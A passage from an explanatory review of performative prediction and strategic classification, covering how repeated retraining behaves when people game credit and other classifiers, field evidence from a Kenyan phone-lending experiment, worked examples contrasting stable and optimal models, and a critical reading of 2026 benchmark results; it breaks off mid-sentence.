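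All the applicants are simulated and know the classifier perfectly, so the experiments don't establish whether real people respond this way. In the 2026 experiments every feature can change, whereas the original credit simulation allowed changes to only three. Simulated borrowers can therefore alter their age as easily as their number of credit lines, which probably makes the classifiers easier to game than they would be in practice. Geary and colleagues write that they chose the TALENT datasets because gaming would be plausible, but it seems implausible in one of them, which concerns whether water is safe to drink.

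## Do real people respond as the models assume?

REGD can learn from real people's responses without knowing why they respond that way, but its convergence theorems assume that the population shifts smoothly when the model changes and that people respond only to the current model, not to earlier ones. Simulations of strategic applicants usually also assume that everyone knows the model, that everyone finds their features equally hard to change, and that changing them does not affect the outcome being predicted. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) note that researchers mostly assume people react rationally, in whatever way benefits them most.

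### Sudden jumps at the cut-off

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, worked out how perfectly informed and rational people would respond as a group. In the example of the bank with a single feature x and a cut-off of 0, an applicant will move up by as much as 2 to qualify. If applicants start evenly spread between −10 and 10, 5 percent start within each unit. After they respond, 10 percent of all applicants have moved to exactly 0, and nobody remains between −2 and 0.

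Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that if perfect responses change a population at all, the resulting distribution cannot be continuous. Giving people different costs does not make it continuous, because a person's cost determines whether they move but not where they move to. If people only approximately maximize their gain, some will go a little past the cut-off, and the pile of people there will spread out. But nobody will stop short of the cut-off, so the gap below it will remain.

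Real scores often show no jump at a cut-off. In 2003, lenders commonly required a FICO credit score of 620 for prime-rate loans, yet scores that year did not jump at 620. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives a restaurant just below a rounding point a reason to post fake reviews, but ratings do not bunch at those points either. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the cut-offs, because teachers raised some students' scores to reach them while grading. The jumps disappeared after New York reformed its grading procedures in 2012.

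The teachers knew the rule and could set the score directly, which borrowers cannot do. The smooth distributions are evidence against precise gaming, but they are consistent with people responding imprecisely or not at all. Lenders also use other information and different cut-offs, which would blur any bunching in the credit scores.

### How a few passive applicants can keep retraining from settling

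Suppose everyone who starts above 0 will repay and nobody else will. The bank refits its cut-off to minimize wrong decisions and can adjust it in steps of 0.01.

If every applicant games the rule, people who will not repay gather at a cut-off of 0. The bank raises the cut-off to 0.01 to exclude them, applicants follow, and the bank raises it again. When the cut-off reaches 1, the people gathered there started between −1 and 1, so half of them will repay. Excluding them no longer helps the bank, and retraining stops.

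If 10 percent of applicants never change their features, retraining does not stop. As the cut-off rises, it excludes more passive applicants who would repay. Only passive applicants remain in the gap below the cut-off, so the bank can accept them by lowering the cut-off to 0. This becomes worthwhile when the cut-off reaches 0.95, even though the bank must also accept the pile of people who will not repay. A new pile then forms at 0, and the cut-off starts rising again.

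Jagadeesan and colleagues studied models that apply a cut-off to a single feature. They proved that if any randomly chosen share of people is passive, however small, no stable cut-off exists and retraining oscillates.

The result concerns the assumption of a smooth response but does not apply directly to REGD. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure loss by counting wrong decisions, and point out that repeated gradient descent is not well defined for that loss. A bank using REGD would train on a smooth, convex loss, such as logistic loss. For such a loss, the pile and the gap do not by themselves rule out a stable model, because the population's sensitivity to the cut-off is finite, at about 0.2.

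### The burden on people who deserve acceptance

Jagadeesan and colleagues' third objection concerns a bank that anticipates gaming and looks for the performatively optimal cut-off. In the example, that cut-off is 2 if everyone games. The bank then makes no mistakes, but good applicants between 0 and 2 must change their features to get loans they already deserve.

Social burden measures this side effect as the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to incur to get it. With a cut-off of 2 and a cost of half the squared distance, it is about 0.13. It would be zero with a cut-off of 0.

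Jagadeesan and colleagues compared perfect gamers with a broad class of other populations, in which people never spend more than acceptance is worth and lowering the cut-off never causes an accepted person to be rejected. They proved that, under mild further conditions, the optimal cut-off and the social burden are both at least as high for perfect gamers as for any other population in the class. The bank can raise the cut-off for perfect gamers without losing good applicants, because those applicants will adjust to meet it, whereas in a less responsive population a higher cut-off turns some good applicants away.

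A bank that wrongly assumes perfect gaming can therefore harm itself as well as its applicants. If only 40 percent of people game the rule, a cut-off of 2 wrongly rejects the other 60 percent of those between 0 and 2, or 6 percent of all applicants. A cut-off of 0 would wrongly accept the 40 percent of those between −2 and 0 who game the rule, or 4 percent of all applicants.

Retraining can impose a smaller social burden than optimizing. When everyone games, retraining from a cut-off of 0 stops at 1, where the burden is about 0.017, an eighth of the burden at 2.

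### People who misjudge the rule

As an alternative, Jagadeesan and colleagues propose the noisy response, in which each person responds optimally to a slightly wrong version of the classifier, one with parameters θ plus a random error of standard deviation σ. The error can represent poor information, a misunderstanding of a published rule, or imperfect control over one's own features.

Suppose three applicants start at −1.5 and the true cut-off is 0. The first believes the cut-off is −0.3, moves there at a cost of 0.72, and is still rejected. The second believes it is 0.4 and moves further than necessary. The third believes it is 0.8, decides that is too far, and doesn't move. Across many people, these errors smooth out the pile at the cut-off and fill in the gap below it.

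A locally stable cut-off then exists even if some people are passive. The optimal cut-off also imposes no more social burden than the one that is optimal under perfect gaming, and in some cases it imposes less. Jagadeesan and colleagues considered adding noise to people's final features instead, but that could make someone put more effort into changing their features than acceptance is worth to them.

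They also proved that the noisy population has finite sensitivity, and concluded that retraining converges for smooth, strongly convex losses. Convergence still requires ε to be below γ/β, which finite sensitivity does not guarantee. In their proof, they showed that probabilities change by at most 1/(2σ) per unit change in the model. Multiplying this by the range of the feature gives an upper bound on ε, which is 10 for a range of 20 and a σ of 1. This bound is very loose for the bank's cut-off. The noisy population is a mixture of groups that each respond perfectly to a slightly different cut-off, so its sensitivity cannot exceed the 0.2 found without noise.

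A bank could estimate σ by asking a sample of people what they think the rule is. But Jagadeesan and colleagues' simulations cannot show whether people's errors actually follow the assumed bell curve.

### Paying people to game an app

The most direct field evidence comes from Kenya, where many lenders score applicants by how they use their phones. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built an app that mimicked these lenders' products. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid cash rewards instead. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, and the app recorded more than 1,000 features of how each person used the phone.

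Each week, the app gave participants a randomly chosen challenge. Some challenges paid for one action, such as 3 shillings per text sent, and the research team used these to estimate how hard each action was to change. Later challenges paid up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified the participant as, for example, a high earner. Between a minimum and a maximum, the payment rose in proportion to a score, so even small improvements in the score earned more money.

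The gradient response assumes this situation. In the research team's formula, a person of average ability changes an action by b/c, where b is the action's reward and c is its cost parameter. This closely resembles the −εθ of the original credit simulation. The main difference is that c varies across actions and ability varies across people.

The formula predicts that doubling a reward doubles the response. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report in the online appendix to the latest version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that this was roughly true, although people seemed to respond less to penalties, for which there was little data. This suggests that people respond smoothly when they are paid for a continuous score, but it provides little evidence about how they behave near a cut-off.

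### Do people face the same costs?

Some actions were much easier to change than others. The final estimates suggest that a reward of one cent per text would lead the average person to send about 29 more texts a week, while one cent per call would lead to about two more calls. Rewarding one action also affected others. In the 2020 data, each cent paid per outgoing missed call came with about four extra texts, though this estimate is imprecise.

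People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues estimated that it was 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th. The figure depends partly on a statistical adjustment that pulls noisy individual estimates toward the average.

Unequal ability to game the score matters because it can change how people rank, which the uniform shift in the original credit simulation could not. If gaming adds 2.5 points for someone who finds it easy and 1 point for someone who finds it hard, the first person can start at 10 and finish at 12.5, ahead of the second, who starts at 11 and finishes at 12.

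Unequal ability to game a rule can also disrupt retraining. In a later manuscript, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulated a population in which half of the people could game ten times as easily as the rest. Full refits alternated between two kinds of rule, and the squared error after deployment went from about 4,200 to 1,500 and back to 4,200. The error was 7 for a rule designed to anticipate gaming. They chose the numbers to illustrate a severe case and did not test small gradient steps.

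A bank that wants to simulate applicants would need to know such costs, which are hard to guess. The research team asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards. Their predictions implied that the cost of changing the number of texts sent was about 100 times the measured one, partly because the calculation assigns a very high cost whenever someone predicts no change. Even so, the team's behavioural model predicted that a rule based on the implied costs would do nearly as well for income as one based on the measured costs.

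### Do people need to know the model?

In the later challenges, the app showed some participants the exact payment formula, with sliders for trying out different behaviour. Others learned only what the app was predicting. The table gives average weekly changes from the 2020 results for people paid to look like high earners, with standard errors in brackets.

| Action | Reward per action | Change with formula hidden | Change with formula shown |
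|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.625 cents | −6.6 (9.9) | +11.8 (9.1) |
| Outgoing texts | −0.395 cents | +14.4 (16.4) | −15.7 (15.0) |
| Incoming texts | 0.065 cents | +12.0 (20.6) | −11.9 (18.8) |

On average, people who saw the formula changed their calls and outgoing texts in the rewarded direction, while those who did not see it changed theirs in the opposite direction. But every change is within about 1.3 standard errors of zero, so chance could explain any of them.

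Jagadeesan and colleagues cite these results as evidence that people respond noisily and both overshoot and undershoot decision boundaries. The table is weak support for this. A standard error measures uncertainty about an average, not variation in how individuals respond. The payments also depended on a continuous score, so there was no decision boundary to overshoot or undershoot.

Better evidence for noise comes from the 2026 appendix, where Björkegren and colleagues tested how well different behavioural models predicted which payment rules would be least accurate. When participants could see the formula, a model with random differences in gaming ability ranked the rules much better than one without them. However, the team chose the amount of noise while watching the results come in, so the test was not fully independent.

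Showing the formula also affected accuracy. The appendix gives the typical prediction error, in dollars, across all the characteristics that the app tried to guess:

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Designed to anticipate gaming | 3.71 | 4.13 |

The standard rule's error was 23 percent higher when people could see the formula, but results from one group make this increase less certain. Among participants whom the app had never before paid for the actions in the rule, its error was 5.12 with the formula hidden and 4.68 with it shown. The first figure has a standard error of 0.45, so the comparison is imprecise, but it does not confirm that showing the formula reduced accuracy. When people could see the formula, the other rule's advantage was about the same in this group as overall.

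People can manipulate a decision rule without everyone knowing its formula. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2011 study of Colombia by Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover, in which local officials learned the rule that determined who could receive social benefits. The manipulation that followed corresponded to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget. In Indonesia, households only had to guess which answer would help them. Another study found that adding a census question about flat-screen televisions there led people to underreport owning them by 16 percent in a later survey, apparently to seem poorer.

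People can also work out a hidden rule over time. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied a phone lender's approvals for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates a problem for the assumptions that people's responses are smooth and have no memory. Data collected under the same model can change little for months, then look very different once someone has understood the model.

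The Kenyan experiment did not test the no-memory assumption. The research team seems to have doubted it, since they designed the app so that once participants had seen the formula for guessing a characteristic, they never got a hidden-formula challenge for that characteristic.

### When the prediction changes the outcome

The Kenyan study also kept outcomes fixed. The app predicted facts such as income, which participants had reported when they enrolled, and sending more texts for a week would not change those facts.

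Schools and job centres often use predictions because they want to change outcomes. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students will graduate and give extra help to those at risk. If the help works, a student's features may stay the same while the outcome changes. If the school ignores the prediction, or the help does nothing, the prediction may have no effect. The forecast's accuracy is not enough to tell which of these happened, since that requires knowing how similar students would have done without the forecast.

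*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a similar case in Germany. A job centre predicts who is likely to remain unemployed for a long time and offers those people training, which may help them find work sooner. The study uses German labour market records from 1975 to 2017, with more than 60 million rows of raw data. However, the example only supposes that the employment service tests a new model in selected job centres, so the study does not measure how job seekers responded to a deployed model.

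Its theory drops two of the assumptions by letting outcomes change along with features and letting the next population depend on the current one as well as on the model. It still assumes that the population responds continuously.

### Has anyone measured the sensitivity?

None of these studies reports a measured value of ε for a deployed system. The Kenyan experiment comes closest. Under the research team's formula, the largest response is about 29 texts a week for each cent of reward per text, which corresponds to ε. But this number describes cash rewards in an experiment, and a lender's borrowers might respond quite differently. It also depends on the units, so determining whether retraining would converge requires β and γ for a loss measured in the same units.

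Rodemann and colleagues use a simpler quantity, the share of people in a sample who change in response to predictions. If 50 of 1,000 drivers switch routes, the response rate is 5 percent. A bank might find this rate easier to observe than ε, but the rate doesn't measure how much people change or how much the model changed.

A bank could estimate ε by deploying two models and dividing the distance between the resulting populations by the distance between the models' parameters. Even with perfect data, this would give only a lower bound on ε, because another pair of models might give a larger ratio.

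## Is the model it settles on a good one?

Even when retraining settles on a stable model, another model may have a lower performative risk. We can calculate the difference exactly in a small example from Perdomo and colleagues.

### A coin that leans toward the forecast

Each outcome in the example is the flip of a biased coin, and the bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose a bank sorts applicants into a riskier group (X = 1) and a safer group (X = −1). Its model has one parameter, θ, and predicts a default probability of ½ + θX. The true probability is

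½ + μX + εθX

μ measures how much the groups' default rates differ without a forecast, and ε measures how much the forecast widens that difference, for example through interest rates. If both are 0.2, then 70 percent of the riskier group and 30 percent of the safer group would default with no forecast.

Under squared loss, the performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ² = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

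A bank that trains only on records from before the model existed chooses θ = μ = 0.2, the static solution. It predicts that 70 percent of the riskier group will default, but the forecast raises the figure to 74 percent. Retraining moves θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and θ eventually settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The performative risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

| Model | θ | Predicted defaults, riskier group | Actual defaults, riskier group | Performative risk |
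|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss even though it overstates the riskier group's default rate by almost seven percentage points and understates the safer group's by the same amount. Squared loss here is the sum of the outcome's randomness, p(1 − p), where p is the true probability of default, and the squared gap between p and the forecast. The stable model's forecasts equal p, so its loss of 0.1875 comes entirely from randomness. The optimal model's exaggerated forecasts push the riskier group toward default and the safer group toward repayment, which makes outcomes less random. This lowers the loss by 0.0086, while the gap adds only 0.0044.

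### Steering people toward the forecast

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which lowers the loss on present customers, from steering, which lowers it by changing the customers. Suppose the bank uses the stable model, whose loss is 0.1875, and considers switching to the optimal one. On present customers, the optimal model would have a higher loss, 0.1944. Deploying it would then change the customers and lower its loss by 0.0111, to 0.1833. Any advantage over a stable model must come from steering, so retraining would not lead the bank to switch, because it compares models only on present customers.

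A firm can gain from steering people's behavior only if it has influence over them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this influence called performative power, the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. Under suitable conditions, performative power limits how much an optimal model can improve on one that fits current data. For example, a traffic app that most drivers use can redirect traffic as well as predict it, while one with few users can only predict it.

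Performative risk does not measure whether people are better off. In the coin example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the default rate in the riskier group from 75 to 76.7 percent and lowers it in the safer group from 25 to 23.3 percent. If 80 percent of applicants belong to the riskier group, the overall default rate rises from 65 to 66 percent. The formula for performative risk does not depend on the sizes of the groups, so the optimal θ is the same for any mix of applicants.

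Steering can also do harm when predictions lead to help. Suppose a school uses the same model to predict which pupils will fail, and gives more support to those with a higher predicted risk, so that ε is −0.2. The stable model predicts that 66.7 percent of the at-risk group will fail, and 66.7 percent do. The optimal model predicts 64.3 percent, but 67.1 percent fail. Because the optimal model understates the risk, pupils get less support and more of them fail, which makes the outcomes easier to predict.

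In a more extreme example from Miller and colleagues, pupils' test scores average whatever the model predicts, but vary more when the prediction is high. Every model in this example is stable. The optimal one predicts zero for everyone, and its predictions are perfect because everyone then scores zero.

A lender's loss function can also leave out harm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a default impoverishes the borrower and reduces the lender's profit, but supervised learning typically models only the lost profit. Adding a fairness rule may not solve this. They cite a 2018 study by Lydia Liu and colleagues, which found that standard fairness rules may leave a disadvantaged group no better off in the long run than training without them.

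### How far apart can the two models be?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between any stable model and any optimal model is at most

2Lε/γ

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in a record. The loss must be γ-strongly convex, but ε does not have to be small enough for retraining to converge. The proof weighs learning against steering. Let d be the distance between the two models.

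1. The stable model is the best fit to its own data. By strong convexity, the optimal model's loss on those data is higher by at least (γ/2)d².
2. Deploying the optimal model moves the population by at most εd in earth mover's distance. This can lower the model's loss by at most Lεd.
3. The optimal model's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so the gain in step 2 must at least cover the cost in step 1. Therefore Lεd ≥ (γ/2)d², and dividing by (γ/2)d gives the bound.

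The optimum cannot be far from the model the method settles on, because the loss from fitting present data badly grows with the square of the distance between them, while the possible gain from steering the data grows only in proportion to that distance.

In the coin example, γ is 2, and L is also 2 if θ must lie between 0 and 1. The bound is then 0.4, about five times the actual distance of 0.083.

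For strategic classification, Perdomo and colleagues converted this into a bound on the difference in performative risk between the stable classifier and the Stackelberg equilibrium:

2Lε(L_θ + Lε)/γ

Here L_θ is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the parameters. The same argument works for the coin, where L_θ is 3 and the bound is 1.36. That bound is useless, because a model that predicts a 50 percent chance of default for everyone has a loss of only 0.25.

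The bound is so loose partly because its proof allows the worse fit in step 1 to count in the optimal model's favour, when it can only count against that model. Steps 1 and 2 together limit the difference to Lεd − (γ/2)d², which is at most (Lε)²/(2γ). For the coin, this limit is 0.04, while the actual difference is 0.0042.

### When retraining finds the worst model

If L is large or γ is small, a stable model may satisfy even the tighter bound and still be very poor. Miller and colleagues constructed a problem in which retraining converges to the worst model available. In their problem, the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², and deploying θ produces z = εθ.

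A theatre's finances could follow this formula. Let θ be the number of shows per week and z the average audience, in suitable units. The theatre's profit is θz − ½θ², where ½θ² is the cost of the shows, which rises faster than their number. Its loss is the negative of its profit. A fuller programme attracts more attention, so z = 0.75θ. Here β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75.

If the theatre takes last season's audience as given, its most profitable number of shows is θ = z, which is three quarters of the previous number. Starting from 8 shows, it cuts the programme to 6, then 4.5, then about 3.4, and eventually closes. Its profit falls from 16 to 9, then to 5.1, and eventually to zero. But since the audience grows and shrinks with the programme, the true profit is ¼θ², which rises with every added show. If the theatre has room for 10 shows, the best programme is all 10, which earns 25. With room for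 more shows, the difference would be larger.

The distance bound does not help here. L is 10, so the bound is 15, but two programmes can already differ by at most 10 shows.

In this problem, the performative risk is concave whenever ε is above γ/(2β), and retraining converges for ε up to γ/β. Between the two thresholds, retraining therefore converges to the model with the highest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues had found a similar effect in a variant of the coin example, where the performative risk is concave once ε exceeds ½, even though the usual convergence condition holds up to 1.

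Miller and colleagues also proved that performative risk is convex whenever ε is at most γ/(2β) and the distribution map satisfies a condition called mixture dominance. The condition requires that, when a model partway between two others is deployed, every model's average loss on the resulting population is no higher than its average loss on the corresponding mixture of the two other models' own populations.

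A convex performative risk makes the optimum easier to find, but it does not make the stable model optimal. In a variant of the price guide example, asking prices average 10 whatever the guide price, but their standard deviation is half the guide price. The stable guide price is 10, with a performative risk of 12.5. A guide price of 8 is below the average asking price but reduces the spread, and its performative risk is only 10. Miller and colleagues show that performative risk in this problem is convex however strongly the spread reacts to the guide price. The stable guide price is 10 in every case, so retraining does not adjust for the reaction at all.

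### The part of the gradient that REGD leaves out

REGD makes these mistakes because it uses only the first part of the gradient of the performative risk, the effect of changing the predictions. In full, the gradient is

average of ∇ℓ(z; θ) + average of ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)

Both averages are over records from D(θ), and p_θ(z) is the probability, or density, of record z under D(θ). The second average is the effect of moving the data, and it weights each record's loss by the relative rate at which that record becomes more common as θ increases.

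For the coin, the first part is 1.6θ − 0.4 and the second is −0.4θ. At the stable value of 0.25, the first part is zero, so REGD stops there on average. The second part is −0.1, so a higher θ would still reduce the performative risk. Raising θ by 0.01 would make another 0.2 percent of the riskier group default instead of repaying. The model predicts a 75 percent chance of default for that group, so each change from repayment to default lowers the squared loss from 0.5625 to 0.0625. At the optimum, the two parts are 0.133 and −0.133, so they cancel.

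Dong and Ratliff, in *Which Echo Chamber?*, treat the part of the gradient that retraining leaves out as a disturbance to gradient descent on the true performative risk. If the disturbance is small enough, retraining ends near a local minimum, a model with lower risk than any model close to it. Retraining reaches the minimum itself if the disturbance vanishes as the model approaches it, or if the disturbance never works against the descent. Performative risk may have several local minima, in which case the starting point determines which one retraining approaches.

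In one simulation, a company hires from two groups with the same distribution of ability. If less than 30 percent of the people it hires belong to group 1, fewer members of that group apply in the next round. If the share is higher, more apply, until they make up half of the applicants. After 300 rounds, the company's classifier ignores group membership, whether or not its first version favoured group 1. But if the first version was unfavourable to group 1, few members of that group apply by then. The final classifier looks fair in both cases, and the difference is visible only in the applicant pool. Each pool of applicants depends on the previous one, so the simulation has a form of memory.

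### How to recover the missing part

Researchers have proposed several ways to account for the missing part, which require different knowledge.

Izzo and colleagues' performative gradient descent uses past deployments to estimate the part of the gradient that REGD omits. Suppose a shop sets a price θ and average demand is 10 − 2θ, but the shop does not know this formula. REGD treats demand as fixed, so it keeps raising the price as long as anyone buys, and settles at 5, where demand and revenue are both zero. But if the shop saw demand fall from 8 to 6 when the price rose from 1 to 2, it can estimate that demand falls by 2 each time the price rises by 1. At a price of 2, REGD's part of the revenue gradient is 6 and the missing part is 2 × (−2) = −4. The full gradient is therefore 2, and it falls to zero at the best price, 2.5.

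When the model has many parameters, the method compares at least that many past deployments at once. It starts with ordinary RGD steps to build up this history. The bank must also know what family of distributions its data follow, such as a normal distribution whose mean depends on θ in some unknown way. If the steps between models are too small, sampling noise hides the change in the data, and if they are too large, a straight line between the models may misrepresent a curved response.

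Izzo and colleagues' main convergence proof covers one parameter and a convex performative risk. In their simulations, the method's performative loss was about 9 percent lower than RGD's for a spam filter and less than a tenth of RGD's for a regression problem. They generated the data from the kinds of distribution that the method assumes, so these results do not show how well it works when that assumption is wrong.

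In the two-stage method of Miller and colleagues, the bank first deploys many randomly chosen models and uses linear regression to estimate how the data move with the parameters. It also deploys a model with all parameters set to zero to collect data without any reaction. It can then simulate the population for any candidate model and search for the optimum without further deployments. The method assumes that the distribution map is a location family, meaning that changing the parameters shifts the whole population uniformly.

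The method was tested on the simulated loan applicants from the original experiment. At ε = 100, its accuracy was only slightly lower than at ε = 0.0001, while greedy and lazy deploy improved little after about 10,000 samples. This was a favourable test, since the simulator produces exactly the kind of shift that the method assumes.

The two-stage method also did clearly better at ε = 0.0001, probably because greedy and lazy deploy had not yet reached the stable model. Miller and colleagues took the result as further evidence that stable models are much worse than optimal ones. That is doubtful, because a weight of 1 moves applicants by only a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation at this setting. With the penalty from the original experiment, the stable and optimal models could be at most about 0.004L apart.

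**Ruling out bad models.** The bank can also search for the optimum without estimating a gradient. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, use the fact that data from one deployment contain information about every other model. If the bank has deployed θ, it can compute any candidate φ's loss on the resulting data. The candidate's performative risk can differ from that figure by at most Lε times the distance between the models:

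Risk(φ, D(θ)) − Lε‖φ − θ‖ ≤ PR(φ) ≤ Risk(φ, D(θ)) + Lε‖φ − θ‖

Suppose the bank in the coin example has deployed θ = 0.25. The candidate φ = 1 has a loss of 0.75 on the resulting data, and the allowance for the shift is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. Its performative risk is therefore at least 0.45, so the bank can discard it without deploying it. The same calculation rules out every θ above 0.65. The optimal model remains a candidate. Its performative risk could be anywhere from 0.161 to 0.228, and the bank has to deploy more models to narrow that range.

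This approach does not require convexity or a particular family of distributions, but the bank must know its loss function and have upper limits on L and ε. A limit on ε is hard to obtain from data. The search can also be slow. Jagadeesan and colleagues evaluate it by its regret, the total excess performative risk of all the models deployed. If people react, the guaranteed average regret over T deployments eventually shrinks only in proportion to T^(−1/(d+2)), apart from logarithmic factors. The dimension measure d is at most the number of parameters and can be much lower when few models are close to optimal. Halving the guaranteed average takes about 8 times as many deployments when d is 1, and about 4,000 times as many when d is 10.

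For strategic applicants, Geary and colleagues calculate the missing part by differentiating the Lagrangian response, which is the search for the change that wins acceptance with the least effort. When the search succeeds, the altered features and the multipliers satisfy a set of equations that also contain the classifier's parameters. If the parameters change slightly, the features must change too for the equations to remain true. The implicit function theorem from calculus then gives a formula for how fast the features change with the parameters.

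In the one-feature example, REGD treats the applicants gathered at the cut-off as fixed, so a slightly higher cut-off appears to exclude them all. The full calculation accounts for them moving up with the cut-off, but it captures only smooth changes. It therefore misses the applicants who would give up because the new cut-off is just out of reach, who are the ones the bank most wants to deter.

The bank must know which features people can change and how hard each one is to change, and it must assume that people know the classifier. The other methods do not need a theory of individual behaviour.

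A wrong assumption about the shift causes an error that more data cannot remove. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result by Lin and Zrnic showing that, when data are scarce, a simple and slightly wrong model of the shift can lead to a better choice than a general search, because the bank can estimate the model from far fewer samples.

### What the full gradient achieved

In 2026, Geary and colleagues tested whether the missing part makes a practical difference. They trained the same kind of neural network in four ways on each of nine datasets. The first method ignored strategic behaviour. The second and third used REGD, one with the gradient response and the other with the Lagrangian response. The fourth used the Lagrangian response with the total gradient, which includes the missing part.

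They then measured strategic accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct after people respond. In the test, people gamed the classifier if either the gradient or the Lagrangian response found a worthwhile way to do so. The table gives the results in percent, with the approximate published margin of error for each dataset.

| Dataset | Strategy ignored | REGD, gradient | REGD, Lagrangian | Total gradient | Margin |
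|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Customer Churn | 80.75 | 67.55 | 81.30 | 85.50 | ±0.9 |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 81.55 | 81.32 | 82.23 | 82.53 | ±0.5 |
| Employee | 74.87 | 76.58 | 76.80 | 76.91 | ±1.4 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.20 | 56.42 | 60.81 | 64.19 | ±0.8 |
| Houses | 93.31 | 93.19 | 95.13 | 96.00 | ±0.4 |
| HR Analytics | 78.84 | 80.25 | 78.71 | 78.21 | ±0.7 |
| Mobile c36 | 62.18 | 63.60 | 85.96 | 64.46 | ±0.5 |
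| Statlog | 71.00 | 68.00 | 69.50 | 71.00 | ±3.2 |
| Water Quality | 60.11 | 57.56 | 58.29 | 62.30 | ±2.1 |

Geary and colleagues label the margins as 95 percent intervals, but the margins appear to be single standard errors, about half as wide. The Statlog accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test set of 200 people. For an accuracy of 71 percent, the standard error would then be 3.21 points, exactly the published margin. The margins in their comparison of how much gaming each response found have the same problem, but the large differences there are still clear.

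REGD with the gradient response was less accurate than training that ignores strategic responses on six of the nine datasets. Only two of these differences, about 13 points on Bank Customer Churn and 5 on Give Me Some Credit, are large compared with the uncertainty. On the other four, the intervals overlap even at their published width. Still, a bank would have had little reason to expect this version of REGD to improve accuracy.

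Much of the problem came from how the applicants' responses were simulated, not from the missing gradient. Replacing the gradient response with the Lagrangian response raised REGD's accuracy on eight datasets, by up to 22 points on Mobile c36. Even then, REGD beat the network that ignored strategy on only five.

The total gradient had the highest accuracy on six datasets and tied with the method that ignores strategic responses on Statlog. On Default of Credit Card Clients, Employee and Water Quality, its published interval overlaps with the runner-up's. Widening the intervals to a true 95 percent makes those for Give Me Some Credit and Houses overlap slightly too, which leaves Bank Customer Churn as the only dataset where its interval doesn't overlap with any other method's. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference. On Give Me Some Credit, for example, the 3-point lead is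 about 2.5 times its standard error if the errors are independent.

On HR Analytics, the total gradient had the lowest accuracy of the four. On Mobile c36, it reached 64.46 percent, compared with 85.96 percent for REGD with the Lagrangian response, a gap far too large to be sampling error. Yet Geary and colleagues write that their method "consistently" achieves higher strategic accuracy. To reduce the computation needed for training, they sharply limited the number of search steps for each response when computing the total gradient. The network may therefore have trained on less accurate responses on Mobile c36, but they report no test of this explanation.

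Comparing the last two methods in the table best tests the missing part, since both use the Lagrangian response. Including that part raised accuracy on seven of the nine datasets. The median change across all nine was a gain of 0.9 points, but the mean was a loss of 0.8 points because of Mobile c36. The margins of error reflect only the size of each test set, so they do not show how much the results would vary if the networks were retrained from a different random start.

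Strategic accuracy also leaves out social burden, because accepting deserving people counts as correct even if they had to change their features first.

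## How much data, computation and redeployment does it need?

In every round, a bank that uses REGD has to collect records, compute an update from them and deploy the result. Customers then have to adapt to the new model. The bank can often reduce one of these burdens by increasing another. In the credit experiment, for example, a single gradient step took much less computation than a full refit, but updating one step at a time took far more rounds.

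### Why the first guarantee needs so many records

Perdomo and colleagues proved that REGD very probably brings the model within a distance δ of the stable one and keeps it there, provided that people do not react too strongly and that the sample in round t has on the order of

(1/(εδ))ᵐ × log(t/p)

records. Here m is the number of entries in each record, and p is the accepted chance of failure over all rounds together. The logarithm appears because the proof divides p among infinitely many rounds, so later rounds get smaller shares and need slightly larger samples.

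A record with 10 features and an outcome has 11 entries. If ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, then εδ is 0.1 and the first factor is 10¹¹. The bank would need about 100 billion records per round, roughly twelve times the number of people alive, before accounting for the logarithm and the theorem's unspecified constants.

The number is so large because the proof requires the sample to match the whole population to within εδ in earth mover's distance. Suppose that every entry of a record can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The sample can match the population closely only if almost every possible record has a sampled one nearby. If "nearby" means in the same cell of width 0.1, a single entry needs 10 records, one per cell. Two entries need 100, and 11 entries need 10¹¹. (The exponent m is correct only for records with at least three entries. With one or two, the number grows roughly as the square of 1/(εδ).)

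The formula also requires more records when people react less, because the permitted sampling error is εδ. If ε is 0.01 and δ is still 0.2, the first factor rises to about 5 × 10²⁹. At ε = 0 the factor is infinite, even though the problem is then ordinary training, which works with far less data.

REGD uses only the average gradient, so the sample doesn't have to match the population in every respect. The typical error of that average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, however many entries a record has. If the model has 10 parameters and each entry of the gradient has a variance of 1 across records, the squared error of the average gradient over n records is 10/n on average. A sample of 1,000 records therefore reduces the typical error to 0.1.

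### Controlling only the gradient's noise

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues based their proof on this weaker requirement. Let G(θ) be the best fit to the data that θ induces, and let φ be any model. They assume that

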